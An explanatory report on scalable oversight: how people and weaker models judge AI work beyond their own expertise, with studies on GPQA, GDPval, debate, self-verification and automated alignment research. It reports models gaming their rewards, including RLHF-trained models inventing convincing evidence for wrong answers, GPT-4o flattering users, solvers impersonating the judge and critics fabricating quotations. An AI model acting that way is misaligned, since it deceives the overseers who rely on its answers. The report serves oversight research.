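In 2023 David Rein and colleagues tested this ability fairly directly with GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were studying for a doctorate in each subject wrote the questions, and tried to make them very hard to answer even with a web search. Other experts in the subject picked the right option 65% of the time. Experts in a different field picked it 34% of the time, and guessing among the four options would score 25%. These non-experts spent more than half an hour on the average question and could use anything on the web except AI assistants.

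If each person either knew the answer or guessed at random among the four options, the non-experts knew about 12% of the answers and the experts 53%.

Choosing from a list is close to checking, because the reader only has to recognise the right answer. Suppose a checker accepts a model's answer only if it is the option they would have picked, and their mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options. A non-expert then accepts 34% of right answers and 22% of wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, 61% of the answers a non-expert accepts are right, a small improvement on 50% for half an hour's work. With an expert checker, 85% of the accepted answers are right.

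GPQA is a harsh test in one way, because its options come without any reasoning, whereas a model can explain its answer and cite sources that a non-expert could look up. But an explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Huemmer, Shyiramunda and colleagues (2025), in *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving*, report that people's belief in AI solutions exceeded the solutions' correctness by up to 80.8 percentage points. They surveyed only 23 people from one campus, so the exact figure means little.

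In September 2024, OpenAI reported that its model o1 had outscored people with doctorates on the hardest part of GPQA. However, experts wrote the answer key, and OpenAI did not claim that o1 had learned from non-experts' judgements.

### Professionals grading their own kind of work

Judges do much better in their own field, although even there they often disagree. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI test built from the work of 44 occupations, including law, nursing and industrial engineering. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human's without being told which was which. They could sometimes guess, because xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

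The professionals estimated that a task took 404 minutes on average, worth $361 at typical wages. Reviewing a model's attempt took 109 minutes ($86), about a quarter as long. But GPT-5 needed about four and a half minutes and less than a dollar of computing per task, so checking its work took about 24 times as long as producing it.

Reviewing GPT-5's attempts and redoing the failures uses up most of the time it could save. GPT-5 is 90 times as fast as a professional if nobody checks its work, but the whole process is only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI if a professional reviews each attempt and redoes the 61% that didn't beat the human version.

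Two graders judging the same work agreed 70.8% of the time, with partial credit when only one called it a tie. If one version is always better and graders make independent mistakes, each grader must be right about 82% of the time, because 0.82² + 0.18² is roughly 0.71. When other experts reconsidered work by GPT-5 that had lost, they rated it the better version 23% of the time. Agreement was highest for weak models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's, so agreement may fall as models improve.

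The graders also judged style and layout. Prompting GPT-5 to check its formatting carefully, among other things, raised its win rate by five percentage points. Good formatting has some value to a client, but a model trained on these grades could raise its grades a lot by improving only its presentation.

In the original GDPval study, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human professional in 47.6% of comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI had reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2. These results show that graders can prefer a model's work to one experienced professional's. But every grader could have done the task, so GDPval doesn't show whether people can recognise work that is beyond everyone in their occupation.

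### Training a model to win approval

Grading 64,000 answers at $86 each would cost about $5.5 million and take about 116,000 hours. Developers therefore rarely have people judge every answer in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a sample of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. The developer then trains the main model to get high scores from the reward model.

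Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human feedback makes a model better or only more convincing. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question on a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge it, during which they could run it and write their own tests. The researchers knew the right answers but did not tell the evaluators.

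| Task | Reward in training | Rise in human approval | False acceptance rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Model trained on chatbot users' preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The false acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so their rise isn't due to a change in which questions it failed. The evaluators didn't put in less effort either, since on the programs they spent slightly more time and wrote slightly more tests after training.

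After training, the models' mistakes were harder to spot. On the reading task, their arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and used more believable invented evidence. On the programming task, their code was harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed all of these tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

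In a follow-up, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll checked the code and found serious problems with the reading experiment. The reward model scored arguments about a story without ever receiving the story. The main model received such a short extract that about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from it. Some of the programming problems were also missing their endings.

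Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the second reward model in the table. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer main model and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as its reward rose. When they removed the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. However, accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, so the original result was partly due to the older setup.

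They did not repeat the human part of the study, and its measurements are still informative. Wen's evaluators had the passage, and they still accepted many more wrong answers after the model had trained on a reward that could hardly detect errors. The study no longer shows that ordinary RLHF, with a properly informed reward model, has this effect. People judging a superhuman system might, like Wen's reward model, hardly be able to detect errors, but for a different reason. They would have all the text but lack the knowledge to tell whether it was right.

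Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in real products. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had started flattering users and endorsing bad ideas. OpenAI traced the problem partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### Persuasion and the number of claims

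Models are now very good at changing people's minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people argued for positions on British policy in text chats, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the positions and spent an average of eight paid hours on research. The debaters moved participants' ratings by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money.

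The AI systems and the debaters argued for the same positions, so the experiment shows that how far people are convinced depends on who is arguing as well as on the position. It doesn't show that people accept false answers more often. Policy views partly reflect values, so a change of five or thirteen points isn't right or wrong in the way a chemistry answer is. People might also have changed their minds because the AI gave them accurate information they hadn't known.

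The AI's advantage seems to have come from the speed and length of its replies. They averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Over six exchanges, the median length of a conversation, that is roughly 1,800 words against 320. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had been coached on how the AI argues. Checking every claim is far more work when claims arrive this quickly, and a judge who doesn't check them may treat the number of claims as evidence.

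### Critiques and rubrics

Christiano suggested giving the judge help, and researchers have tried several kinds. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise summaries, and people who read its critiques found about 50% more flaws. But the researchers also found signs that models could detect some flaws without describing them, so a judge relying on the critiques could miss those flaws.

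Two years later Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained CriticGPT to find bugs in code written by a model. It caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many real bugs as it did alone, with fewer false reports. These models are long out of date, but the critics used in later methods also miss or invent flaws.

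Experts can also do part of the judging in advance by writing a rubric, a list of what a good answer should include or avoid, with points for each item. For HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, 262 doctors wrote 48,562 different criteria for 5,000 conversations about health. A model marks each answer against the criteria for that conversation. A rubric makes judging much easier, because someone who could not treat a heart attack can still see whether an answer tells a person with chest pain to call an ambulance.

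HealthBench also gives some evidence about how models compare with doctors. By the doctors' own criteria, they were able to improve on answers from OpenAI's September 2024 models when they could see them, but on average they could not improve on answers from the April 2025 models.

A rubric can probably train a model to be more thorough than any single doctor, because it combines what many doctors know and every answer is checked against every item. It is much less useful for rewarding an insight that none of those doctors had. An answer gets no points for pointing out a dangerous interaction between two drugs if nobody put that interaction in the rubric. A long answer that covers every item scores well even if a patient would struggle to find the sentence that matters most.

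### Making two models argue

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a more ambitious kind of help, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge. They hoped that it would be harder to defend a lie than to expose one. An experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues in 2024 supported the idea. People without access to a story had to choose between two answers to a question about it. They chose correctly 60% of the time without help and 88% of the time after reading a debate between models that had the story. However, these judges could have understood the story if they had been given it, and software showed them which of the debaters' quotations were genuine.

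Other experiments had mixed results, especially when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Most of them also used debate only to help a judge decide, without training the debaters against that judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, did train them, on hard competition-style mathematics problems. Their setup at Google DeepMind worked as follows:

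1. A model writes a solution to a problem.
2. The same model, now acting as a critic, argues that the solution is wrong.
3. A smaller, weaker model judges the exchange eight times.
4. The solver's reward is the share of the eight verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward is the rest.
5. Training improves the model in both roles but leaves the judge unchanged.

The researchers had an answer key but used it only to measure accuracy, except when they trained one copy of the model on it for comparison. They trained another comparison copy without a critic. The table gives each copy's best score on problems kept out of training.

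| Training | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic thus closed 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key, a gain of only two points. The critic mattered more later in training. Without it, accuracy peaked and then declined while the reward kept rising. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the solver's answers included text written as if by the judge or a critic. The judge's own comments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With the critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer, which is important because a developer with no answer key would not know when to stop training.

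The judge scored only 66.7% when it tried the problems itself, yet it trained a model to score higher, even without the critic. This is direct evidence for the optimists, but the step was fairly small, because the model being trained already had more potential than the judge and the judge could solve two-thirds of the problems without help. No people took part in the judging.

When the critic had no length limit, it wrote long critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues therefore penalised critiques that exceeded a limit of 50 to 150 words. Hackenburg's result suggests that limit is sensible for human judges too, but a subtle error might need more than 150 words to explain. The researchers also tried a judge that could not reason before answering and was limited to fewer than 50 words. The critic then made up quotations, and the judge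 often accepted them. Letting the solver reply nearly restored the original accuracy.

A critic rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict also had trouble. It improved only slowly, even though the model learned to label solutions accurately as right or wrong when the researchers used the answer key to train it.

Two other studies that Kenton and colleagues discuss suggest that their result depends on the details. In one, accuracy rose when debaters were trained on easier mathematics, but the critic increasingly won with false objections. In the other, debate without training helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

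### Ruling on one objection at a time

Judging is easier when the judge only has to rule on a specific objection. OSVERIFY filters mathematical proofs this way, and *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to compare models on questions that people might not be able to answer. Eight models each wrote one mathematics question on each of 44 topics, and every model tried to answer the others' questions. The model that wrote a question could then object to an answer, but only by pointing to something a judge could check without understanding the whole answer, such as a step that doesn't follow or an example that contradicts a claim.

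The two models could argue about the objection for up to five turns each. The remaining models then voted, and people decided any case without a unanimous vote. These people had a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science and could use any tool, including AI. Most of the 2,464 attempted answers never reached them, so their work took about 90 hours in total, or a little over two minutes per attempted answer.

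A model could also object that an answer left out too much for anyone to check it. If the judges agreed, the answer lost even if it was correct. This rule applies Christiano's point that a checker can refuse whatever they can't follow. Training on it would reward clear writing, but it would also penalize correct ideas that are hard to explain.

This is another one-sided check, so an answer that survives may still be wrong. Marro and colleagues looked for pairs of surviving answers to the same question that contradicted each other, so that at least one had to be wrong. They found contradictions in 160 of the 3,779 pairs, or 4.2%. The rate was 14% to 18% for pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5, by far the weakest of the eight models, and at most 0.4% for pairs from the leading models. The low rate for the leading models is encouraging but doesn't prove their answers are accurate, since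 strong models may agree because they make the same mistake.

To imitate people judging systems far beyond them, the researchers also replaced the human judges with weaker models. Even with GPT-3.5 as the judge, the eight models ranked in almost the same order. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models differed so much in ability that a judge who made many random mistakes would still put them in roughly the right order, as long as the judge was more likely to uphold a valid objection than an invalid one.

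In a further analysis, Marro and colleagues treated the judgments of GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, as correct. The models' answers were right 16% to 99% of the time, but GPT-5.4 agreed with 88% to 96% of their critiques. Even weak models were therefore fairly reliable when they reported an error. However, nobody had trained these models to win arguments before this kind of judge, and Kenton's critics became misleading only through training. The method also needs errors that someone can point to. Marro and colleagues doubt that it would work as well for ethics or policy, where people may disagree about what counts as an error.

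### Whether this is oversight research

Critiques, debate and rulings on single objections are central examples of scalable oversight. Optimists think developers have little commercial need for this research. Yet Leike, a leading defender of the view that checking answers is easier than producing them, co-wrote both the 2022 paper on critiques and the CriticGPT paper.

An optimist could call some of this ordinary engineering. Hiring doctors to write rubrics takes money and organisation but no new idea. OpenAI built CriticGPT to help the people who check its models' answers for training, which is normal product improvement. If that counts as engineering, the optimists' view still holds for much professional work.

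Kenton and colleagues think that, without limits on the debaters, debate training will probably teach them to fool the judge. They don't fully understand why their version worked, and they have shown it only on problems with known answers. A company would have to do more research before using debate to train a model to give better legal advice than any lawyer.

Such a company would have a commercial reason to pay for that research, but only up to a point. Companies gain most from finding errors that customers eventually notice, such as a flaw that makes a contract fail in court. They gain much less from finding errors that leave customers satisfied, which are the kind that training a model on approval rewards.

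## Language models checking their own answers

Paying professionals to judge a model's answers is slow and expensive, so developers often have the model judge them instead. The model writes several answers to each question, scores them, and trains on the highest-scoring ones. The developer adds no new information, so this can help only if the model is better at recognising right answers than at producing them. Researchers have measured when that is true.

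### Measuring the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation–verification gap as

gap(A, B) = J(A filtered by B) − J(A),

where J is average accuracy, A is the model that produces the answers and B is the model that checks them. When a model checks its own answers, A and B are the same.

Suppose a model writes ten answers to a question and four are right. It scores all ten, and the developer keeps the five with the highest scores. If three of those five are right, accuracy has risen from 40% to 60%, a gap of 20 points. A model that scored its answers at random would have a gap of zero on average. If a model tended to score its wrong answers higher than its right ones, and only one of the five was right, the gap would be −20 points.

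Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the gain by the room for improvement. Here the model gained 20 of a possible 60 points, so its relative gap is a third.

In the notation of the first section, the example has p = 0.4, t = 3/4 and f = 2/6, and the gap is

p(1 − p)(t − f) / (pt + (1 − p)f).

This is positive whenever the checker accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, but its size also depends on p. A checker with t = 0.8 and f = 0.2 adds 33 points when a third of the answers are right, 3 points when one in a hundred is, and less than 1 point when 99 in a hundred are. A small gap can therefore mean that the checker is poor, or that the problems are far too hard or too easy for the producer. The measure also does not include the computation the check requires.

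### Which models and tasks showed a gap

Song and colleagues tested models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, released in 2023 or 2024. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and checked each answer once. One method scored an answer by the probability the model gave to the word "Correct". In another, the model wrote out its reasoning and then gave a verdict or a mark out of ten. In a third, it compared answers in pairs, as in a knockout tournament.

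On school and competition mathematics, the medium-sized and large models had a positive gap whenever they reasoned before judging. The smallest models mostly had none, even though they got some answers right. When the models marked answers out of ten, the relative gap grew steadily with training computation.

Models in the study also checked each other's answers. With the other model held fixed, the gap was larger when the checker was stronger and smaller when the producer was stronger, because a stronger producer's remaining mistakes were harder to spot. This is a difficulty for anyone who hopes to supervise a strong model with a weaker one, and in some of these pairings the gap was zero or negative.

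Every model gave its own answers ten out of ten more often than any other score. Combining checks helped somewhat. For the largest Qwen-2 model, the best single check added 2.5 points, and keeping only answers that passed all three checks added 3.7.

The most surprising result came from 4 × 4 sudoku grids, which take only 48 readings of a cell to check. The Qwen-2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) had a gap of about zero. The model with 72 billion parameters improved from 8.8% to 25.8%, so about three-quarters of the grids it kept were still wrong. A few lines of code would have identified every correct grid. A particular model may therefore be unable to carry out a check even when the check is easy. Song and colleagues suspect that the models had seen plenty of marked mathematics in training but very little marked sudoku.

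A model can also improve on its first attempt and still do worse than people. The largest model nearly tripled its accuracy but was still much worse at these puzzles than an ordinary adult who knows the rules.

Factual questions showed almost no gap. The Qwen-2 models answered up to 41% of 3,610 trivia questions correctly, and filtering their answers changed that accuracy by less than one point at every model size. This may be because a model that doesn't know who won an election has nothing to check its answer against, though later work suggests that whether checking helps depends on where the wrong answers come from.

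### Facts a model can recognise but not recall

In *The Future of Facts* (2026), Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre taught eight fairly small models made-up facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. During training, they regularly asked each model to name the cure and to judge whether a proposed cure was right. All the models learned to judge proposed answers before they could produce the answer themselves, but this gap usually closed once a model had seen the fact often enough.

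When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the old answers collapsed, while their ability to recognise those answers declined more slowly.

The check failed to reject answers that had become outdated. When the researchers replaced the answer in every training sentence with a new one, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one when asked about it. Nothing in the new sentences indicated that the old answer was now wrong, and most real news also leaves this out.

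Large commercial models have similar gaps between producing and checking answers about real facts. GPT-5.4 gave the correct final score for 50% of basketball games from around 2013. When checking scores, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. The gap was small for share prices in recent years, which the model recalled well. Some gap always remained for winning lottery numbers, which few people write about. More reasoning made little difference to how often the models produced the right answer, presumably because reasoning can't recover a forgotten score.

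If GPT-5.4 rejected its own wrong scores equally reliably, filtering would raise its accuracy on those games from 50% to 87%. It probably rejects them less reliably, because a model that misremembers a score when answering is likely to misremember it when checking too. Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong scores, whereas the models in the trivia test had to judge their own mistakes. The newer models may also be better checkers.

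Another of their tests supports the first explanation. They asked models whether a particular song had held a particular place in the American music chart in a given week. The models were more likely to reject a random song from the top ten than one that had held the place a week earlier or later. A false acceptance rate measured on random wrong answers would therefore underestimate how often models accept the near misses that a good producer of answers tends to make.

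### Finding and checking on the web

A model that can search the web doesn't have to rely on its memory to check an answer. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) counted how many times models used a search tool to answer a question, and how many times to check a proposed answer. In one of the harder questions, the model has to identify a video game from 1992 using clues about other games in its series. It might have to look through hundreds of games to find the right one, but it can check a suggested game by looking up each clue.

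The table shows the average number of searches per question. BrowseComp and its Chinese version contain questions whose answers are deliberately hard to find, while GAIA's questions usually take less searching.

| Model | BrowseComp: find / check | Chinese version: find / check | GAIA: find / check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 75.3 / 18.0 | 48.3 / 9.0 | 17.4 / 10.6 |
| K2 | 27.8 / 11.2 | 38.2 / 6.3 | 6.2 / 5.8 |
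| Qwen3-2507 | 32.4 / 11.3 | 18.8 / 9.7 | 9.7 / 7.9 |

On the hard sets, finding an answer took two to six times as many searches as checking one, but the difference nearly disappeared for K2 on GAIA. On a fourth set, the researchers judged finding and checking about equally difficult and didn't use a checker. Checking therefore saves the most searches on hard questions, where a developer most needs the saving, at least when the question comes with a list of clues.

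Checking answers was also a better use of extra searches than making more attempts. GLM-4.5 got 35.7% of BrowseComp questions right by taking the most common of eight answers. Increasing the number of answers to 32 took about 560 more searches per question and raised accuracy to 40.8%. Having the model check the original eight answers, and weighting the vote by its confidence in each, took only about 100 more searches per question and raised accuracy to 45%. The test used 100 questions, so the four-point difference in accuracy between the two methods could be luck, but the difference in the number of searches is too large to be.

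These counts measure effort, and a model can check quickly and still be wrong. Tongyi DeepResearch was the best model in the study at searching for answers but was poor at checking them, so Zeng and colleagues had GLM-4.5 check its answers. On its own, Tongyi was right 43% of the time and GLM-4.5 only 19%. Together they reached 69%, partly because of the checks and partly because the system voted over 16 attempts. This result is more hopeful for weak checkers than the one from mathematics, probably because the web supplied evidence that neither model had.

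### Why self-training levels off

Filtering a model's answers once is useful, but developers would like to repeat the process until the model is far better. Song and colleagues tried this with four Qwen-1.5 models on school mathematics. The gap in accuracy between filtered and unfiltered answers fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models with 7 billion parameters as for those with 72 billion.

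The filter helps less as the producer improves, because there are fewer mistakes left to remove. That alone would only slow the model's progress towards 100%. Progress stops before that point because the producer and the checker make some of the same mistakes.

Suppose that 40 of a model's 100 answers are right, 30 contain errors that its own checks catch, and 30 are wrong because of a flaw that also affects its checks. Filtering out the answers that fail the checks leaves 70, of which 57% are right. If the model is then trained to imitate these answers perfectly, 57% of its next answers will be right and 43% will contain the errors its checks miss. All of them will pass the filter, so the gap between filtered and unfiltered accuracy will be zero, and further rounds will leave the model at 57%.

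A filter can also discard right answers. In the same experiment, single attempts were right more often in later rounds, but the chance that at least one of many attempts was right fell. The researchers think the models may have rejected right answers that they rarely gave, which would make those answers even rarer.

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe the levelling-off with two equations,

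dS/dt = −αE and dV/dt = −βE.

S is the model's uncertainty about the answers it normally gives, and V is its uncertainty about the answers it selects as its best. Lower is better for both, and t is the amount of training. E is the force driving the improvement, which they approximate as k(S − V) − b, so it weakens as the gap between S and V narrows. They assume that α is larger than β, which means the producer improves faster than the checker and gradually catches up. Both curves then flatten exponentially, and the producer's total improvement is

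α/(α − β) × (S₀ − V₀ − b/k),

where S₀ and V₀ are the starting values.

For example, let S start at 10 and V at 8, with α twice β and b equal to zero. S falls by 4 and V by 2, so both end at 6 and improvement stops. A larger initial gap would have allowed more improvement. If b is above zero, improvement stops while a gap of b/k remains.

The exponential curves closely fit ten rounds of training on the small model Phi-4-mini, but many processes that level off would produce similar curves. A more serious problem is that S and V measure uncertainty, and a model can be certain and wrong. The selection step also favours answers that the model is confident about, which almost guarantees that V is lower than S.

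Accuracy also rose, with Phi-4-mini going from 30% to 45% on the competition mathematics questions it trained on. Some of that gain may come from better formatting, since Song and colleagues found that part of their first-round gain came from models learning to write the answer in the required form.

According to the equations, a developer can raise the limit by using a better checker. Sun and colleagues tested something close to this by replacing some of the selected answers with answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3. The final accuracy of two small models on competition problems rose by about 1 and 3 points, but there was no consistent gain on school mathematics.

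### Rewarding agreement and confidence

A developer can even skip the check and reward an answer for matching the most common answer in the batch. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show where this leads. Let m be the probability that the model gives the most common answer. If training ran to completion against that reward, the new probability would be

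m·e^(1/β) / (m·e^(1/β) + 1 − m),

where β now stands for how strongly training holds the model close to its previous version. With β = 1, an answer that the model gives 60% of the time rises to 80%, then 92%, then 97%. Real training moves only part of the way at each step, but in the same direction. The formula doesn't contain the right answer, so a common mistake becomes nearly certain in just the same way.

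In their experiments, a small Qwen3 model trained on about 17,000 mathematics problems at first matched a copy trained on the true answers, but then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. The researchers tried five rewards based on agreement or confidence and adjusted the settings of each. Nearly every run eventually got worse, and even the most stable settings they found failed after about 1,000 steps. One reward made the model's answers too short, and two others made it repeat itself.

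To see what was happening, they trained the model on 25 problems one at a time. For 22 of them, training only made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred, right or wrong. For the other three, its answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

Surprisingly, training on wrong answers could still help. The model improved on other mathematics tests after training on 32 problems for which its most common answer was nearly always wrong. Training probably made it favor its most common answer more strongly in general, which helps on problems where that answer is right. Training on 128 problems or fewer was stable, while training on 512 or more led to failure.

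He and colleagues had better results when the model actually checked its answers. In the number puzzle Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model proposed a solution, then judged in a separate prompt whether it was correct, and that verdict became the reward. Around training step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the model found wrong answers that its own check accepted, but they recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising. A version already trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60% correct to more than 80%.

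The researchers present this as a way to overcome the limits of confidence-based rewards. It may be, but the check in Countdown is simple arithmetic, which the model could already do fairly well. They haven't shown that it works when the check requires the same understanding as the answer.

### Learning only from failed checks

A model may be able to detect that an answer is wrong even when it can't reliably confirm that one is right, because a single mistake is enough to reject an answer. OSVERIFY uses this difference to filter mathematical proofs, model-written critiques rely on it to help human judges, and *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses it for training.

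They first measured how far to trust each verdict. The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, before training.

| Problems | Check | Failed answers that were wrong | Passed answers that were wrong | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO (programming) | Public tests | 100% | 64.5% | 12.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | Public tests | 100% | 24.0% | 10.8% |
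| CodeContests (programming) | Public tests | 100% | 20.7% | 8.7% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | Rules about format and allowed values | 100% | 73.0% | 65.2% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | The model itself | 95.8% | 46.3% | 87.5% |

The 100% figures arise because the researchers chose checks that every correct answer has to pass. Carelessly written tests would score lower, as the audits of SWE-bench showed.

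The tests for TACO catch 88% of wrong programs, yet almost two-thirds of the programs that pass are wrong. This is because the model seldom solves these problems. The two figures imply that only about 6% of its programs were right.

The model's check of its own mathematics was by far the weakest. When the model reported an error, it was nearly always right, but it missed seven errors out of eight. About half of its answers were right, and keeping only those that passed the check would raise that share to about 54%, a gain of three or four points.

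Xu and colleagues' method, NOPO, only makes failed answers less likely. Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it never rewards an answer for passing. It also limits in two ways how strongly it penalizes failed answers.

Training pushes against a failed answer less strongly as the answer becomes less likely. The strength of the push is proportional to 2rᵇ/(1 + rᵇ), where r is the answer's current probability divided by its probability before training, and b is a positive setting. With b = 1, this expression equals 1 at the start of training and 0.18 once the answer is a tenth as likely as it was then.

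NOPO also multiplies the push away from failed answers by the share of the batch that passed. If 4 of 16 answers pass, the other 12 get a quarter of the full push. If none pass, the model learns nothing from that problem, because a push would move it away from one set of failures with no sign of a better alternative, and it might well arrive at another set.

This doesn't get rid of wrong answers that pass. When failed answers become less likely, all other answers become more likely, including the wrong ones that pass. But a trick that always passes no longer gets more reward than an honest answer that sometimes fails for lack of skill, because neither is rewarded.

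The table compares Qwen3-4B before training, after ordinary RLVR and after NOPO on CodeContests. It gives the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, judged by complete tests that neither method used in training.

| Attempts per problem | Before training | Ordinary RLVR | NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 37.2% | 26.9% |
| 16 | 41.2% | 43.8% | 50.5% |
| 512 | 51.1% | 48.5% | 67.0% |

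Ordinary RLVR made the model's first attempts much better but slightly reduced the number of problems it could solve at all. NOPO barely changed the first attempts but greatly increased that number. The improvement carried over to three other sets of programming problems that the model hadn't trained on, where it solved an average of 29.5% within 16 attempts after NOPO, compared with 23.3% after ordinary RLVR and 23.7% before training.

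The improvement depended on a decent check. On OlympiadBench, where the model checked itself, NOPO raised the share of problems solved within 16 attempts from 73.8% to only 75.3%. For a model twice the size, ordinary RLVR did slightly better than NOPO on that benchmark.

Xu and colleagues describe the gain at 512 attempts as an expansion of what the model can do. That seems fair for this small model, though the programmers who set these contest problems already had solutions to them. The extra solutions are useful only to someone who can pick them out. If one of 512 programs is right and 8.7% of the wrong ones pass the public tests, about 44 wrong programs pass along with the right one.

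## Research results that no outside test settles

Programming contest organizers can run the complete tests to find the one correct program among 45 that look right. A research question has no such tests, because researchers choose questions that nobody has answered yet. They have to judge a result by the evidence they can gather, which is far more plentiful in some kinds of research than in others.

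Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people can evaluate it:

- "Number go up" research tries to improve a measurement, such as how well a model predicts text.
- "Normal science" includes most of biology and physics. People judge it with experiments and mathematics, but they also have to decide whether an experiment was worth doing and what it means.
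- "Conceptual research" includes philosophy and speculation about the distant future. No experiment or proof is available when people have to judge it, so they can only think and argue.

The categories depend on the available checks, not on the thinking involved. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith counts it as normal science because people could test its predictions. Work can also change category. He classes the 2018 proposal for debate between two AI systems as conceptual research, but eight years later Kenton and colleagues could train models that way and measure the result.

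Alignment research includes all three kinds. Carlsmith, a philosopher, thinks people have a good record of judging normal science but a fairly weak record of judging conceptual research, where disagreements tend to persist.

### Ten failures with a score

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could reduce ten alignment failures for which measurements already existed. These included deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and obeying instructions hidden in the data a model is processing. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for a training method to reduce it in a small open model. Each agent read earlier research, wrote a short paper describing its method, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the result. The agents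 shared their scores and code and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

Each failure had three to five public benchmarks. If a model scored b on a benchmark before training and s afterwards, and a perfect score is 1, the method closed

(s − b) / (1 − b)

of the gap. Going from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half of it. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if the model fails to improve on any one benchmark. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would therefore score 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 33%.

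Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. They hid one benchmark from the agents and used Petri, an AI auditing tool, to try to provoke the trained models into misbehaving. The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures, and the Petri results improved for almost all of them. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over.

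For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas. They submitted 30, covering seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

This comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the AI result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If those methods were all equally good, luck alone would put the top score about 2.6 standard deviations of measurement error too high. The human ideas were also easy to beat on three of the seven failures, where none of them improved every benchmark while passing the check on general abilities.

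The winning methods also look like ones human researchers could have found. In the work on the tendency to agree with users, 98% of the agents' proposals used the same basic technique, which built on published work. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to their results. The agents' advantage was being able to try a great many variations, at about $4 an hour in model use.

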